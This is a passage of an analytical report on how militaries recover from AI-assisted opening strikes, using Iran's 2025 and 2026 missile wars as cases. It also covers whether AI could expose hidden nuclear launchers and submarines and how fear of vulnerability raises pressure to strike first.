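Launchers explain the later decline much better. Iran has big underground missile bases, but each can launch only one missile at a time, so Iran relied on trucks that carry a missile into the open and fire it. Most of the missiles it used were probably liquid-fueled models that take a long time to fuel at the launch site. Israeli drones circled overhead throughout, and every launch gave away the launcher's position. According to Cicurel, drones destroyed 200 launchers, about half of those Israel put out of action.

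Iran began with an estimated 350 to nearly 500 launchers and had about 100 left at the end, so it lost between 71 and 80 percent of them. Its waves of 20 to 33 missiles shrank to one or two, while a decline in proportion to the launcher losses would have left between four and ten missiles per wave.

The remaining gap could come from poor coordination or from caution. Reddy, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Iran Update Special Report, June 18, 2025, Evening Edition*, relay the Israeli military's view that Iran was struggling to coordinate large attacks and was not saving its missiles. Cicurel thinks Iran also chose small waves to expose fewer launchers at once. Both can be true. Israel also kept killing commanders. On the night of June 16 it killed Ali Shadmani, who had taken over Rashid's headquarters four days earlier.

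The loss of commanders probably caused most of the delay, and the loss of launchers most of the decline. Commanders were much quicker to replace, because a government can promote a general within hours but needs far longer to build a launcher, especially under air attack.

Iran rebuilt its missile force, or came close, in eight months of peace. Israel estimated that Iran had 1,000 to 1,500 of its 2,500 medium-range missiles left in June 2025. By February 2026 it had roughly 2,500 again, according to Israeli figures in The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026). The Israeli military also put Iran's launchers at about 470, nearly five times the number it thought had survived. Some of those were probably old launchers that Iran had dug out of blocked tunnels, so part of the original loss was never permanent. The rebuilding also gave Iran's enemies a reason to attack again,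 and one American aim in the next war was to destroy its missile force.

### Iran after February 28, 2026

The second attack, on February 28, 2026, went further than the first. US and Israeli forces killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader and commander in chief, along with senior officers of the Guards. US forces alone hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from Maven and Claude. The attack fit the description of the decapitation strike that many analysts of military AI fear, because it was fast, AI-assisted, and aimed at the person with authority over everything else.

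Iran fired missiles within hours of the opening attack. JINSA counted 428 ballistic missiles and 345 drones launched at Israel and Iran's neighbors across the Persian Gulf on the first day (JINSA's *Iran’s Missile Launches Have Fallen Sharply Since Start of War, Data Shows*). In June 2025, with Khamenei still in power, Iran had taken 18 hours to fire its first missiles.

Iranian officials credit this to "mosaic defense", a scheme General Mohammad Jafari introduced in 2005. Iran had watched the United States topple centralized governments in Afghanistan and Iraq within weeks, and Jafari responded by reorganizing the Guards into 31 separate commands. Each has its own weapons, intelligence and communications, and can call on the Basij, a volunteer militia. If a command loses contact with Tehran, it carries on under instructions it already has.

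The scheme was mainly meant to resist a land invasion, with local units fighting on as insurgents behind enemy lines. For missile forces, the important step was delegating authority to fire. FDD Action's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), the readout of a briefing by two analysts who supported the war, reports that before the attack Iran had given the commanders of its provincial missile bases "use or lose" authority to launch. The commanders could therefore fire even if the Supreme Leader was dead and communications were down.

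Mosaic defense existed on paper in June 2025 too, but Iran hardly used it. Small Wars Journal suggests several reasons, and the most convincing is that the June attack took Iran by surprise. Before the second war, by contrast, the United States carried out its largest military buildup in the region since 2003, so Iran had weeks to write instructions, name deputies and disperse its units.

| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
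|---|---|---|
| Strategic warning | little | weeks |
| Leaders killed at the start | senior officers | Supreme Leader and senior officers |
| First missiles | about 18 hours | within hours |
| Launchers lost early on | a third by day 4 | 60 to 75 percent in about a week |
| Fall in missile fire over about five days | 82 percent | 90 percent |

The comparison supports the view that losing commanders delays missile fire, while losing launchers reduces it. Once Iran could fire without its top commanders, the delay disappeared, but its fire declined even more steeply because it lost launchers faster. JINSA's *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* again identifies launchers as the scarcest part of Iran's missile force.

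The comparison is imperfect because Iran had both more warning and a looser command system the second time. A centralized force with three weeks' notice might also have responded within hours. Iran was also firing at the Gulf states this time, so it could use short-range missiles that could not have reached Israel.

Killing Khamenei disrupted the chain of authority only briefly. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, appointed his son Mojtaba. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* cites US Air Force doctrine that attacks on leaders work best when one hard-to-replace person holds power, and argues that where institutions share power, an attack produces a successor instead of a collapse. Mojtaba is by most accounts at least as hard-line as his father, and the Guards may have come out stronger. The essay also argues that by killing the leader on the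 first night, the attackers used up their most powerful threat before any negotiation and convinced the survivors that the regime itself was at stake.

### Fewer missiles and a closed strait

About five days into the war, JINSA predicted that Iran could lose its ability to fire missiles at Israel within days or a week. Launches were down 90 percent, and JINSA estimated that about 75 percent of the launchers were gone.

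The trend then flattened. The Express Tribune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on March 13 that a week of intense bombing had left the number of surviving launchers almost unchanged. Israeli officials said they had destroyed about two-thirds of the launchers, up from 60 percent the week before. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* cites an Israeli figure of 70 percent of launchers disabled by day 16. The launchers that survive the first week are presumably the best hidden or the least used, so each one takes longer to find than the last.

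"Disabled" also covers different kinds of loss. In one Israeli count of about 280 launchers, strikes had destroyed around 200 and trapped another 80 behind collapsed tunnel entrances. An army with bulldozers and a week without strikes can dig out some of the trapped launchers.

After almost four weeks, Iran's missile attacks were down 90 percent and its drone attacks 95 percent, according to Just Security's *Iran Built a Military to Survive the American Way of War*. Dozens of Iran's senior leaders were dead. But Iran had damaged at least 11 US bases, shot down at least a dozen large American drones, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf through which much of the world's oil and gas passes.

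A 90 percent fall from the first day's 428 missiles still leaves about 43 a day, close to Iran's daily average in June 2025. More importantly, closing a strait takes far fewer weapons than overwhelming a missile defense. Shipowners stay away if they think there is a real chance of losing a tanker, whether Iran has 50 launchers or 500. *Strategic Attack on Iran* points out that the existence of a threat matters as much as its size. The attackers had destroyed most of Iran's ability to fire large salvos, but Iran used its remaining weapons to threaten shipping, which did not require them.

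Iran's daily launches suggest that the opening attack defeated it, but if recovery is measured by whether a state can still affect the outcome, Iran did very well. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that by the time President Trump signed a memorandum with Iran in June, his overriding aim had shrunk to reopening the strait. The United States offered sanctions relief in exchange for safe passage through the strait, which had been open before the war.

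The agreements did not last. The two sides reached a ceasefire on April 7, after nearly six weeks of fighting. Later that month they announced that the strait was open, but Iran closed it again within hours (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). By mid-July renewed American strikes and Iranian attacks on ships had left the June deal "in tatters" (AP, *Trump backs away from plan to charge fees*, 2026). The United States restored its blockade of Iranian ports, and Trump announced another round of strikes on August 2.

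In late November, talks were stalled and the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than in March, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). On November 21, an Iranian attack set fire to an industrial site in Bahrain. On December 4, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Iran had called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable and that tankers were again coming under attack. The strait is no longer completely closed. The US military says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months and that its blockade has turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels.

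Iran has survived, but it has suffered heavily. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* cites a human rights group that has documented 1,701 civilian deaths, and puts the number of displaced people at up to 3.2 million. The blockade is hurting an economy that was already in crisis before the war. It is unclear whether Iran can rebuild its missile force a second time under a blockade and continuing strikes. It managed the first time partly because its enemies left it alone for eight months.

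The United States and Israel also had no army ready to exploit the shock, unlike Israel in the Sinai in 1967. *Strategic Attack on Iran* argues that the opening phase moved faster than Iran's leaders could respond, but that nothing was in position to turn this into a lasting gain. The advantage therefore shrank as Iran adapted. Iran's survival is good evidence that bombing alone, even very fast bombing, may fail to bring down a large state. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if ground forces had invaded the same morning.

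### What local launch authority costs

Letting commanders fire without asking also risks strikes on the wrong country. Early in the 2026 war, Iranian weapons hit Oman, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, blamed units that Tehran could not reach directly. He described the military's units as "independent and somewhat isolated" and said they were acting on general instructions given before the attack.

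Araghchi had a motive to say so, since a mistake by a cut-off unit is less embarrassing than a deliberate attack on a neighbor. But if he was telling the truth, mosaic defense was working as designed, because the units kept fighting without contact with Tehran. The lack of contact also meant that Tehran could not tell them whom not to attack.

Instructions written before a war can't anticipate much of what happens in it. A government may decide on the third day to spare one neighbor because it is willing to mediate, or to stop firing for a night so that talks can begin. Under central command, that takes one order, but with 31 commands, the order has to reach every commander, and each has to believe it is genuine. An enemy that has been destroying communications makes this harder, and may then blame the government for attacks the government tried to stop.

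"Use or lose" authority also adds pressure to fire early. A local commander who expects drones to find his launchers within the hour has a strong reason to fire now, even if the country would be better off if he waited. In June 2025 the leadership could choose to hold launchers back. A commander who sees only his own base can't judge whether his missiles would be more useful today or next week. Such advance authority would be far more dangerous with nuclear weapons.

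Decentralized units also coordinate poorly. A salvo of several hundred missiles that all arrive within minutes needs a shared plan and synchronized timing. Iran's response on the first day in 2026 was very large, probably because it had been prepared in advance, but Iran then fell back to small waves faster than in 2025. Launcher losses explain most of the faster decline, but isolated commands could hardly have coordinated large salvos even with more launchers.

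Attackers can adapt too. The analysts at the FDD Action briefing wanted to collapse the provincial bases first and then hunt the mid-ranking officers who command them. This would take longer than killing one leader, but each officer's death would leave a unit with less guidance.

The April ceasefire is some evidence against the worst version of this problem. Large-scale fighting stopped, which means that somebody in Tehran could still restrain most of the force after five weeks of bombing. Smaller attacks continued, and outsiders can't easily tell whether any came from commanders acting alone. But Iran's leaders have openly claimed so many attacks on ships that disobedience can't be the main reason the truces broke.

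Ukraine found a middle way in 2022. Its small units could largely fight as they saw fit, especially around Kyiv, but its president was alive, visible and able to reach his generals. Ukraine got much of the benefit of local initiative without leaving the decision to stop fighting to dozens of people. This was possible because Russia failed to kill Zelensky or cut him off. Governments can't count on that, so others will probably copy the more drastic Iranian arrangement.

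### How far the three cases carry

In all three cases, the defender took heavy losses in the first 48 hours but was still fighting after the attacker had planned to finish. Heavy early losses therefore do not have to end resistance, even when AI helps the attacker inflict them. The cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why the defenders were able to keep fighting.

The clearest pattern is that states with more warning responded faster. Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026 had weeks of strategic warning and responded within hours, while Iran in June 2025 had little warning and took 18 hours. But there are only three cases, and by 2026 Iran had changed its command system and learned from the previous war, which may also explain its faster response.

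The attackers also had different aims. Russia wanted to replace Ukraine's government and take its land, so Ukraine's survival clearly meant that the plan had failed. In June 2025 Israel mainly wanted to damage Iran's nuclear and missile programs. It could achieve much of that even while Iran kept firing, so Iran's survival is weaker evidence that the opening strike failed. In 2026 American aims shifted between destroying missiles, changing the regime and opening the strait, and whether the opening attack succeeded depends on which of these aims it is judged against.

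AI's contribution is even harder to isolate. The attackers destroyed Iran's launchers faster in its second war than in its first, but they had learned from the first, and the US Air Force and Navy took part in the second from the first hour. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that hunting mobile launchers had produced poor results in both American wars against Iraq, and that Israel's 2025 campaign was arguably the first to succeed at scale. Better software may have helped, but so may drones that can circle for a day over a country with no working air defenses. Without AI, the opening strikes might have done nearly as much damage, but Iran might have recovered sooner if its enemies had needed longer to pick new targets after the first week.

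A country's size may matter more than any of this. When Israeli aircraft made western Iran too dangerous for launchers, Iran moved them to the area around Esfahan, some 1,600 kilometers from Israel. Reddy and colleagues point out that three of Iran's missile types could not reach Israel from there, but the country was large enough to allow the retreat. Ukraine is smaller than Iran but larger than France, and it had friendly countries along its western border.

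Kuwait had neither advantage in August 1990. Iraq overran it in about two days, and the ruling family fled to Saudi Arabia. An American-led coalition spent months assembling an army and then drove the Iraqis out, which Kuwait's own forces could not have done. A small state on flat ground next to a much stronger neighbor may be unable to recover on its own, however much time it has, with or without AI. Faster targeting would still make its first two days worse. The Baltic states are in a similar position, except that they already have allied troops on their soil.

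Taiwan's geography would make recovery harder in some ways and easier in others. The island is about 400 kilometers long and at most about 145 wide, so Chinese missiles can reach every part of it, and it has no equivalent of Esfahan where launchers could move. Supplies would have to come by sea or air, past the attacking force, and a blockade could prevent Taiwan from rebuilding even if many of its weapons survived the first week. But an invader would have to cross at least 130 kilometers of water, then land an army on the few suitable beaches. That would take far longer than driving into the Sinai and give surviving missile crews large, slow targets. Taiwan also has mountains and tunnels where it could hide small mobile launchers. The outcome would depend mainly on whether enough of those launchers could still fire during the days when the ships were crossing.

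In a fight over one small island, the garrison might have a single radar, a few launchers and no room to move them. An attacker with good intelligence could destroy all of it and land troops the same morning. The country that owned the island might keep the rest of its forces, its government and its allies, but have no way to retake the island except by invading it.

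## Whether AI can find the forces meant to survive a first strike

In the salvo model, a fleet could become unable to strike back while half its ships were undamaged. A nuclear force can lose much more than half of its strength and still strike back, because one surviving submarine may be enough. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

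Rivals know where each other's missile silos are, so a nuclear state that wants to be sure of retaliating keeps some weapons hidden. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China have both submarines and road-mobile launchers, large trucks that carry a missile and can hide in tunnels or under bridges or netting. If AI exposed these forces, leaders who waited for an attack to land before deciding how to respond would risk losing the means to retaliate.

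Many of these forces are hidden only part of the time. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime and send them out only on higher alert, and most states have only a fraction of their submarines at sea. A surprise attack would therefore catch most of the force at known locations. With a few days of strategic warning, states can send these launchers and submarines out, so that they are no longer fixed targets.

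### Five steps to destroy one launcher

An attacker has to detect something, identify it as a launcher, track it, pass its location to a weapon, and strike before it moves.

Radar satellites can detect vehicles at night and through cloud, but the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) notes that each of their three modes has limits. One detects only moving objects, so it misses parked launchers. Another has a narrow field of view, so operators must already know roughly where to point it. The proposal argues that analysts who ignored these limits have overestimated the sensors.

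AI probably helps most with identification, partly because a mobile missile launcher rarely travels alone. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016), a launcher needs guards in their own vehicles, and most countries separate the missile crew from the warhead crew for safety. These people have to communicate, so an enemy can monitor their messages. It can also follow the vehicles with drones, satellites, hacked security cameras or phone cameras. Software can search all that material for the right kind of convoy, which no team of analysts could do by hand.

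Tracking a mobile launcher is harder than spotting it once. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher, the attacker takes 5 minutes to identify it and pass on its location, and a missile takes another 25 minutes to arrive. At 40 kilometers an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometers, an area of about 1,260 square kilometers, though roads and terrain would narrow it somewhat. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometers, the attacker needs about 45 warheads to cover the full area. If AI cuts the first 5 minutes to 1, the attacker still needs more than 30 warheads, because most of the delay is the missile's flight. A sensor that kept following the launcher and corrected the missile's aim would help the attacker far more.

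Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, examined this contest for China's DF-31 missile and a radar satellite system the United States was then proposing. Li concluded that China could not be sure its launchers would survive, because the American arsenal was so large. But Li also found that relatively simple countermeasures might stop the satellites from tracking the launchers continuously, so the United States could not be sure of destroying them.

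### Destroying nearly all of them

The next table shows the results when an attacker tries to destroy 20 or 100 launchers at once, with an equal chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 20 | Chance of destroying all 20 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | about 1 in a million | practically zero |
| 90% | 2 | 12% | 0.003% |
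| 95% | 1 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 0.1 | 90% | 61% |

An attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each launcher will therefore probably face retaliation from at least one. Even 90 percent is hard to reach, because all five steps have to work. If each step works 98 percent of the time, the attacker destroys a given launcher only about 90 percent of the time. To reach 99.5 percent, each step has to work 99.9 percent of the time.

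These figures assume that the attacker's chance of finding one launcher doesn't depend on whether it finds the others, which could be wrong. Suppose an attacker breaks into the network that sends orders to the launchers, with a 90 percent chance of exposing all 20 and a 10 percent chance of exposing none. The average number destroyed is still 18, but the chance of destroying all of them rises from 12 to 90 percent. A single security failure could therefore be more dangerous than years of gradual improvement in satellites.

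The hunt for Iran's launchers is the closest thing to a real test. Iran lost about 75 percent of them in the first week or so of the 2026 war. Even at that rate, a country with 20 nuclear launchers would still have five. The comparison also overstates how well an attacker would do, because Iran's launchers gave away their positions by firing, and a nuclear launcher that did the same would already have retaliated.

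### Lieber and Press's case

The best-known argument that hidden forces are becoming vulnerable comes from the political scientists Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons. States have protected those weapons by hardening them (putting them in strong silos), concealing them, and keeping many of them. Lieber and Press argue that more accurate weapons are making hardening less effective, better sensors are making concealment less effective, and cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to target.

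As accuracy improved, the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent in 2017, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an article summary published by the Belfer Center. At those rates, one warhead fired at each of 200 silos would have left 182 intact in 1985 and about 20 in 2017.

Firing a second warhead at each silo would reduce the 20 to about two, if the warheads fail independently. This was difficult during the Cold War because a first warhead that exploded off target could destroy or deflect the second. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains that accurate weapons mostly remove this problem. A warhead that fails in flight does not explode near the silo, so the next one can get through. Accurate weapons can also be smaller and burst high enough to avoid fallout, so an attacker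 might expect far fewer civilian deaths and find the strike more tempting.

To hit a missile truck, an attacker must also know where it is. Lieber and Press contrast the difficult hunt for Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991 with what radar satellites, drones and ground sensors can do today. They also mapped how much of North Korea's road network such sensors could cover, and found that its launchers would be very exposed.

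Ludvik accepts the general trend but points out that, according to a footnote in the article, these results don't carry over directly to Russia or China. China's area is about 80 times North Korea's, and Russia's is about 140 times. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green question the assumption that satellite passes every 24 minutes, together with drones and other aircraft, would be enough to follow launchers whose crews are trying to hide. In 24 minutes, a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour can travel 16 kilometers and drive into a tunnel.

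The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lieber and Press think the most powerful countries should still be able to field forces that can survive a first strike, but weaker ones will struggle to. Ludvik largely agrees, but adds that small arsenals have been vulnerable before. In several crises, stronger states considered destroying them but never did, for reasons that included conventional deterrence, alliances and geography.

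### Why submarines are harder to find

Submarines move through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for them. Low-frequency sound travels far under water, but the ocean distorts it. Submarines are also getting quieter, while shipping is making the ocean noisier. Winter-Levy said nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they have collided with each other.

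Missile submarines have not always been this safe. According to the Belfer Center summary, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Soviet submarines were louder than American ones, and to reach the open Atlantic they had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy could listen for them. Russia and China now tend to keep their missile submarines closer to home, where their own forces can protect them. Ludvik notes that Lieber and Press had to rely on the Cold War record because current data are secret. That record shows that a whole submarine force can become vulnerable, but not whether today's forces are.

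AI could help find submarines by combining many signals that are each too weak to be convincing alone. A program might match a faint sound with a surface wake in a satellite radar image and a small change in the Earth's magnetic field caused by the steel hull. Underwater drones could add sensors and follow a submarine once it is found.

The number of sensors needed is a problem, however. A sensor that detects submarines within 1 kilometer covers about 3 square kilometers, so an attacker would need over 3 million of them to cover 10 million square kilometers of ocean. Some would have to be placed in waters that the defender patrols and could clear of sensors.

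Limited battery power makes it hard for drones to follow submarines. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a drone that doubles its speed uses about eight times as much power. A nuclear submarine can speed up until the drone's battery runs out, though the submarine makes more noise at higher speed. Drones also have trouble reporting what they find, because radio barely penetrates seawater. A drone must either surface or send its report by sound, which is slow and may reveal the drone's presence. The submarine's navy can also mislead drones by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

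Waiting outside an enemy's naval base for submarines looks more practical than searching an ocean for them, because every submarine has to leave port. This tactic would matter most against a country like Britain, which may have only one missile submarine on patrol. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of tracking each submarine, and those chances are independent, it has only a 12 percent chance of tracking all the submarines in a force of 20. The defender can also sweep the approaches to its ports for drones.

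Winter-Levy cited work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. His estimate allows for countermeasures on both sides, but it would be less reassuring if AI greatly sped up the underlying science.

### A thought experiment about faster science

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes such a case as an illustration, not a prediction. In this scenario, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030, so by 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The US Navy plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one is first deployed, undersea sensing would already be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

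The paper gives some reasons to take the idea seriously. Researchers have long tried to use AI to separate a submarine's magnetic signal from background noise. AI is also starting to help researchers look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. But as of February 2026, Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough in such superconductors, and the factor of ten is an assumption.

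A submarine's magnetic field weakens roughly with the cube of distance, so a detector 1,000 times as sensitive works only ten times as far away, and only if other magnetic noise doesn't mask the signal. Still, if the range rose from 1 kilometer to 10, the attacker in the earlier example would need about 32,000 sensors, which a rich country could conceivably buy, instead of over 3 million.

The example also assumes that AI speeds up only the finder's work. If AI made submarines quieter and decoys better just as quickly, the finder might gain nothing. But equipment lifetimes favor the finder, because a navy can replace drones every few years, while a submarine hull has to last for decades.

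### Whether AI helps the hider more

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may do more for deception than for detection. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, point out that a hider knows its own forces, so it can record exactly how its launchers look on radar and how their crews talk on the radio, then train software to produce convincing fakes. The finder has to learn from whatever examples it can collect, and the hider can mix fakes into those. Geist and Blumenthal call the resulting software "fog of war machines", automated planners meant to keep an enemy confused.

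*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) describes two more arguments about the limits of data, both from Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). The first is that anyone searching for these forces with unreliable data needs a theory of which data to ignore. If that theory is wrong, more data may make the search worse.

The second argument is about the computation needed to track targets across satellite pictures. Suppose a satellite photographs ten identical trucks on three passes, and an analyst wants to know which dots show the same truck. There are about 13 trillion ways to match the dots. If the hider adds ten decoys, there are about 6 followed by 36 zeros. Computer scientists class matching across three or more pictures as NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method solves every case quickly.

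Lin, who admires the book, points out two gaps in this argument. First, the difficulty applies to the worst cases, and real battlefields may usually be easier. A truck can't travel 300 kilometers between two pictures, for instance, so the software can discard most of the matches. Second, an approximate answer may be good enough. It often would be in an ordinary battle, where a commander who finds 90 percent of the enemy's tanks is doing very well. But an attacker who finds 90 percent of the enemy's nuclear launchers will probably still face retaliation. Geist's argument is therefore strongest for nuclear launchers, even if computers keep getting better.

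RAND reached a similar conclusion in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), by Zachary Burdette and six colleagues. One of the four competitions is hiding versus finding. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes how the hider's software might direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic, move real forces while no satellite is overhead, and sometimes reveal a real unit to add to the confusion. The RAND report argues that even a superintelligent AI can't analyze information it doesn't have. Geist is one of its authors, so it isn't independent support for his earlier work.

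The report analyzes war in general and includes no test against nuclear forces, but armies are already practicing some of these methods. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an enemy's AI.

The failure of a past forecast of perfect detection also supports Geist. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". But in 2026, after weeks of trying, the United States still could not find all of Iran's launchers.

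### If the finder has much better AI

Geist's argument assumes that the hider keeps up with the seeker. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, considers a country with a large lead in AI and reaches the opposite conclusion. Pimpale argues that finding and destroying an entire nuclear force has always been possible in principle, and that the main obstacle has been expense. By the mid-2030s, AI that does most of the engineering could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then afford large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones, plus enough interceptors to stop the few missiles that survived. The lagging country could dig tunnels and build decoys, but the leader would counter these defenses faster than the other side could invent new ones. Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to reach that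 point.

This partly answers RAND's point about missing information, because a country with ten times as many sensors has more information. Interceptors also relax the demand for perfection. In the earlier example, an attacker who expects two of 20 launchers to survive might accept the risk if it could reliably shoot down two missiles. (It would still have to worry about submarines with many more.)

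Some of the technology is doubtful, however. Pimpale suggests that satellites could use laser pulses to find submarines down to 200 meters. NASA's ICESat-2, a satellite that maps shallow seabeds with a laser, reaches only about 40 meters in very clear water. The returning light falls exponentially with depth, so if 1 percent came back from 40 meters, about one ten-billionth would come back from 200, and better software can't do much about that loss. Radar can detect a submarine's wake only under certain conditions, and Pimpale acknowledges that the satellites would find submarines only intermittently, so drones would have to do the tracking.

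Cheap hardware doesn't decide which side wins either. Suppose a country adds 900 decoys to its 100 launchers, at $1 million each, and the attacker needs a $10 million weapon for every object it cannot rule out. The decoys cost $900 million and force the attacker to spend $9 billion more. If AI cuts the attacker's costs by a factor of ten, that extra spending falls to $900 million, the same as the cost of the decoys. The attacker gains more by recognizing the decoys. But if its software rejects 90 percent of the decoys and mistakes 5 percent of the real launchers for decoys, five launchers survive.

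Testing is also harder for the attacker, who may not encounter the best decoys until the war starts, than for the defender, who can try them out on its own sensors. Pimpale accepts that the need for physical experiments would eventually limit the pace of research, however clever AI becomes.

The main problem for a country hiding its forces is that it may not know what it has to adapt to. Pruet and colleagues point out that a country might be unable to observe advances made inside an adversary's data center. If it doesn't know that its submarines have become detectable, it has little reason to change how it operates them. A secret breakthrough could therefore give an attacker a chance to strike before countermeasures appear, a possibility Winter-Levy didn't rule out. The attacker would still need to find the launchers and the submarines at the same moment, and to trust a system it had never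 used in war.

Geist's argument looks stronger for Russia and China, which have large territories, many launchers and the means to respond. Pimpale's is more worrying for countries that have small arsenals or that fall years behind in AI without noticing.

### Why doubt matters without a working strike

A country can't easily check whether its hidden forces are still hidden. A rival that has learned to track its submarines will keep that secret, so months without incident don't show that the submarines are safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

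The same estimate can also affect the two sides differently. Suppose both believe there is a 5 percent chance that an attack would destroy the defender's whole nuclear force. The attacker doesn't strike, because it would face a 95 percent chance of nuclear retaliation. But the defender may find even a 5 percent chance of losing its only guarantee of survival far too high. Nikita Lalwani, who appeared on 80,000 Hours with Winter-Levy, doubted that a president would accept an AI system's assurance that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, but China's leaders can't rely on an American president being that skeptical.

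*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that as attacks on nuclear forces become more feasible, all nuclear powers have to assume a growing risk of losing theirs. They may respond by building more weapons, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes as one way to offset better tracking. Better deception doesn't remove the problem, and Geist and Blumenthal expect it to produce "a more jittery world", because each side knows that the other may be hiding something and neither can easily prove that it isn't.

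Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike forces to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems more often than states that trust them. He also describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. During one, a government could lose confidence in its submarines years before anyone could find them.

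## How fear of losing quickly changes launch rules and the pressure to strike first

A government that starts to doubt its hidden forces are safe can build more of them or hide them better, but both take years. In a crisis, it can more quickly loosen its launch rules or strike first. Schelling examined striking first in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which opens with the example of a burglary.

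### The homeowner and the burglar

A homeowner hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may fear that the homeowner is about to shoot, or that the homeowner expects the burglar to shoot, and either fear gives him a reason to shoot first. It looks as if a small fear on each side should keep increasing the other's fear until somebody shoots.

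Schelling tested this idea with a game between two states. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a fixed probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or a mistake, and both sides know these probabilities. If both are 20 percent, waiting is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so nobody attacks on purpose. If both are 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack at once. Mutual fear adds nothing to the original risk until the probabilities pass 50 percent, when war becomes certain. So calm players who know the same facts don't gradually frighten each other into war.

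Fear can multiply between nervous players if each becomes more likely to fire as the other looks more frightened. Schelling found that a warning system can have the same effect even when everyone is calm. Its operators can demand less evidence before reporting an attack, which makes them less likely to miss a real one but more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber. A side that grows more afraid of attack demands less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake and gives the other side good reason to demand less evidence too. Depending on the numbers, the risk of attack either levels off or keeps rising.

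Better AI warning software could reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, but a frightened government could erase the whole gain by demanding less evidence before launching.

### A threshold for striking first

A simpler rule shows what leaders would have to believe before they struck first. Let *F* be the loss they expect from a war they start and *S* the loss from being struck first, both compared with peace. If they think the chance of being attacked is *p*, waiting costs them *p* × *S* on average, while striking costs *F*. They do better by striking if

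*p* > *F* / *S*

In 1988, Kent and colleagues compared the harm from striking with the harm from waiting in much this way, and found no undue pressure on either superpower to strike first. The numbers in the next table are only illustrations.

| Situation | *F* | *S* | Chance of attack at which striking first pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Both sides get better at finding launchers | 40 | 160 | 25% |
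| The same, with better recovery | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| The same, with much better recovery | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| Being struck first is no worse than striking first | 40 | 40 | 100% |

In the second row, *F* falls because an attacker expects less retaliation, and *S* rises because a victim expects to lose more. Leaders who see a 30 percent chance of attack would have waited before, but now they strike.

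The ability to recover reduces the pressure to strike first. Hidden launchers, spare command posts and successors who know their jobs all lower *S* toward *F*. Once the two are equal, even leaders who are certain of an attack gain nothing by striking first. The enemy's ability to recover also reduces the pressure, because it increases the losses from starting a war. If *F* rises from 40 to 80 while *S* stays at 160, the threshold goes back up from 25 to 50 percent.

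A state can therefore become safer by making its rival less vulnerable. Schelling compared the two sides to business partners who don't trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

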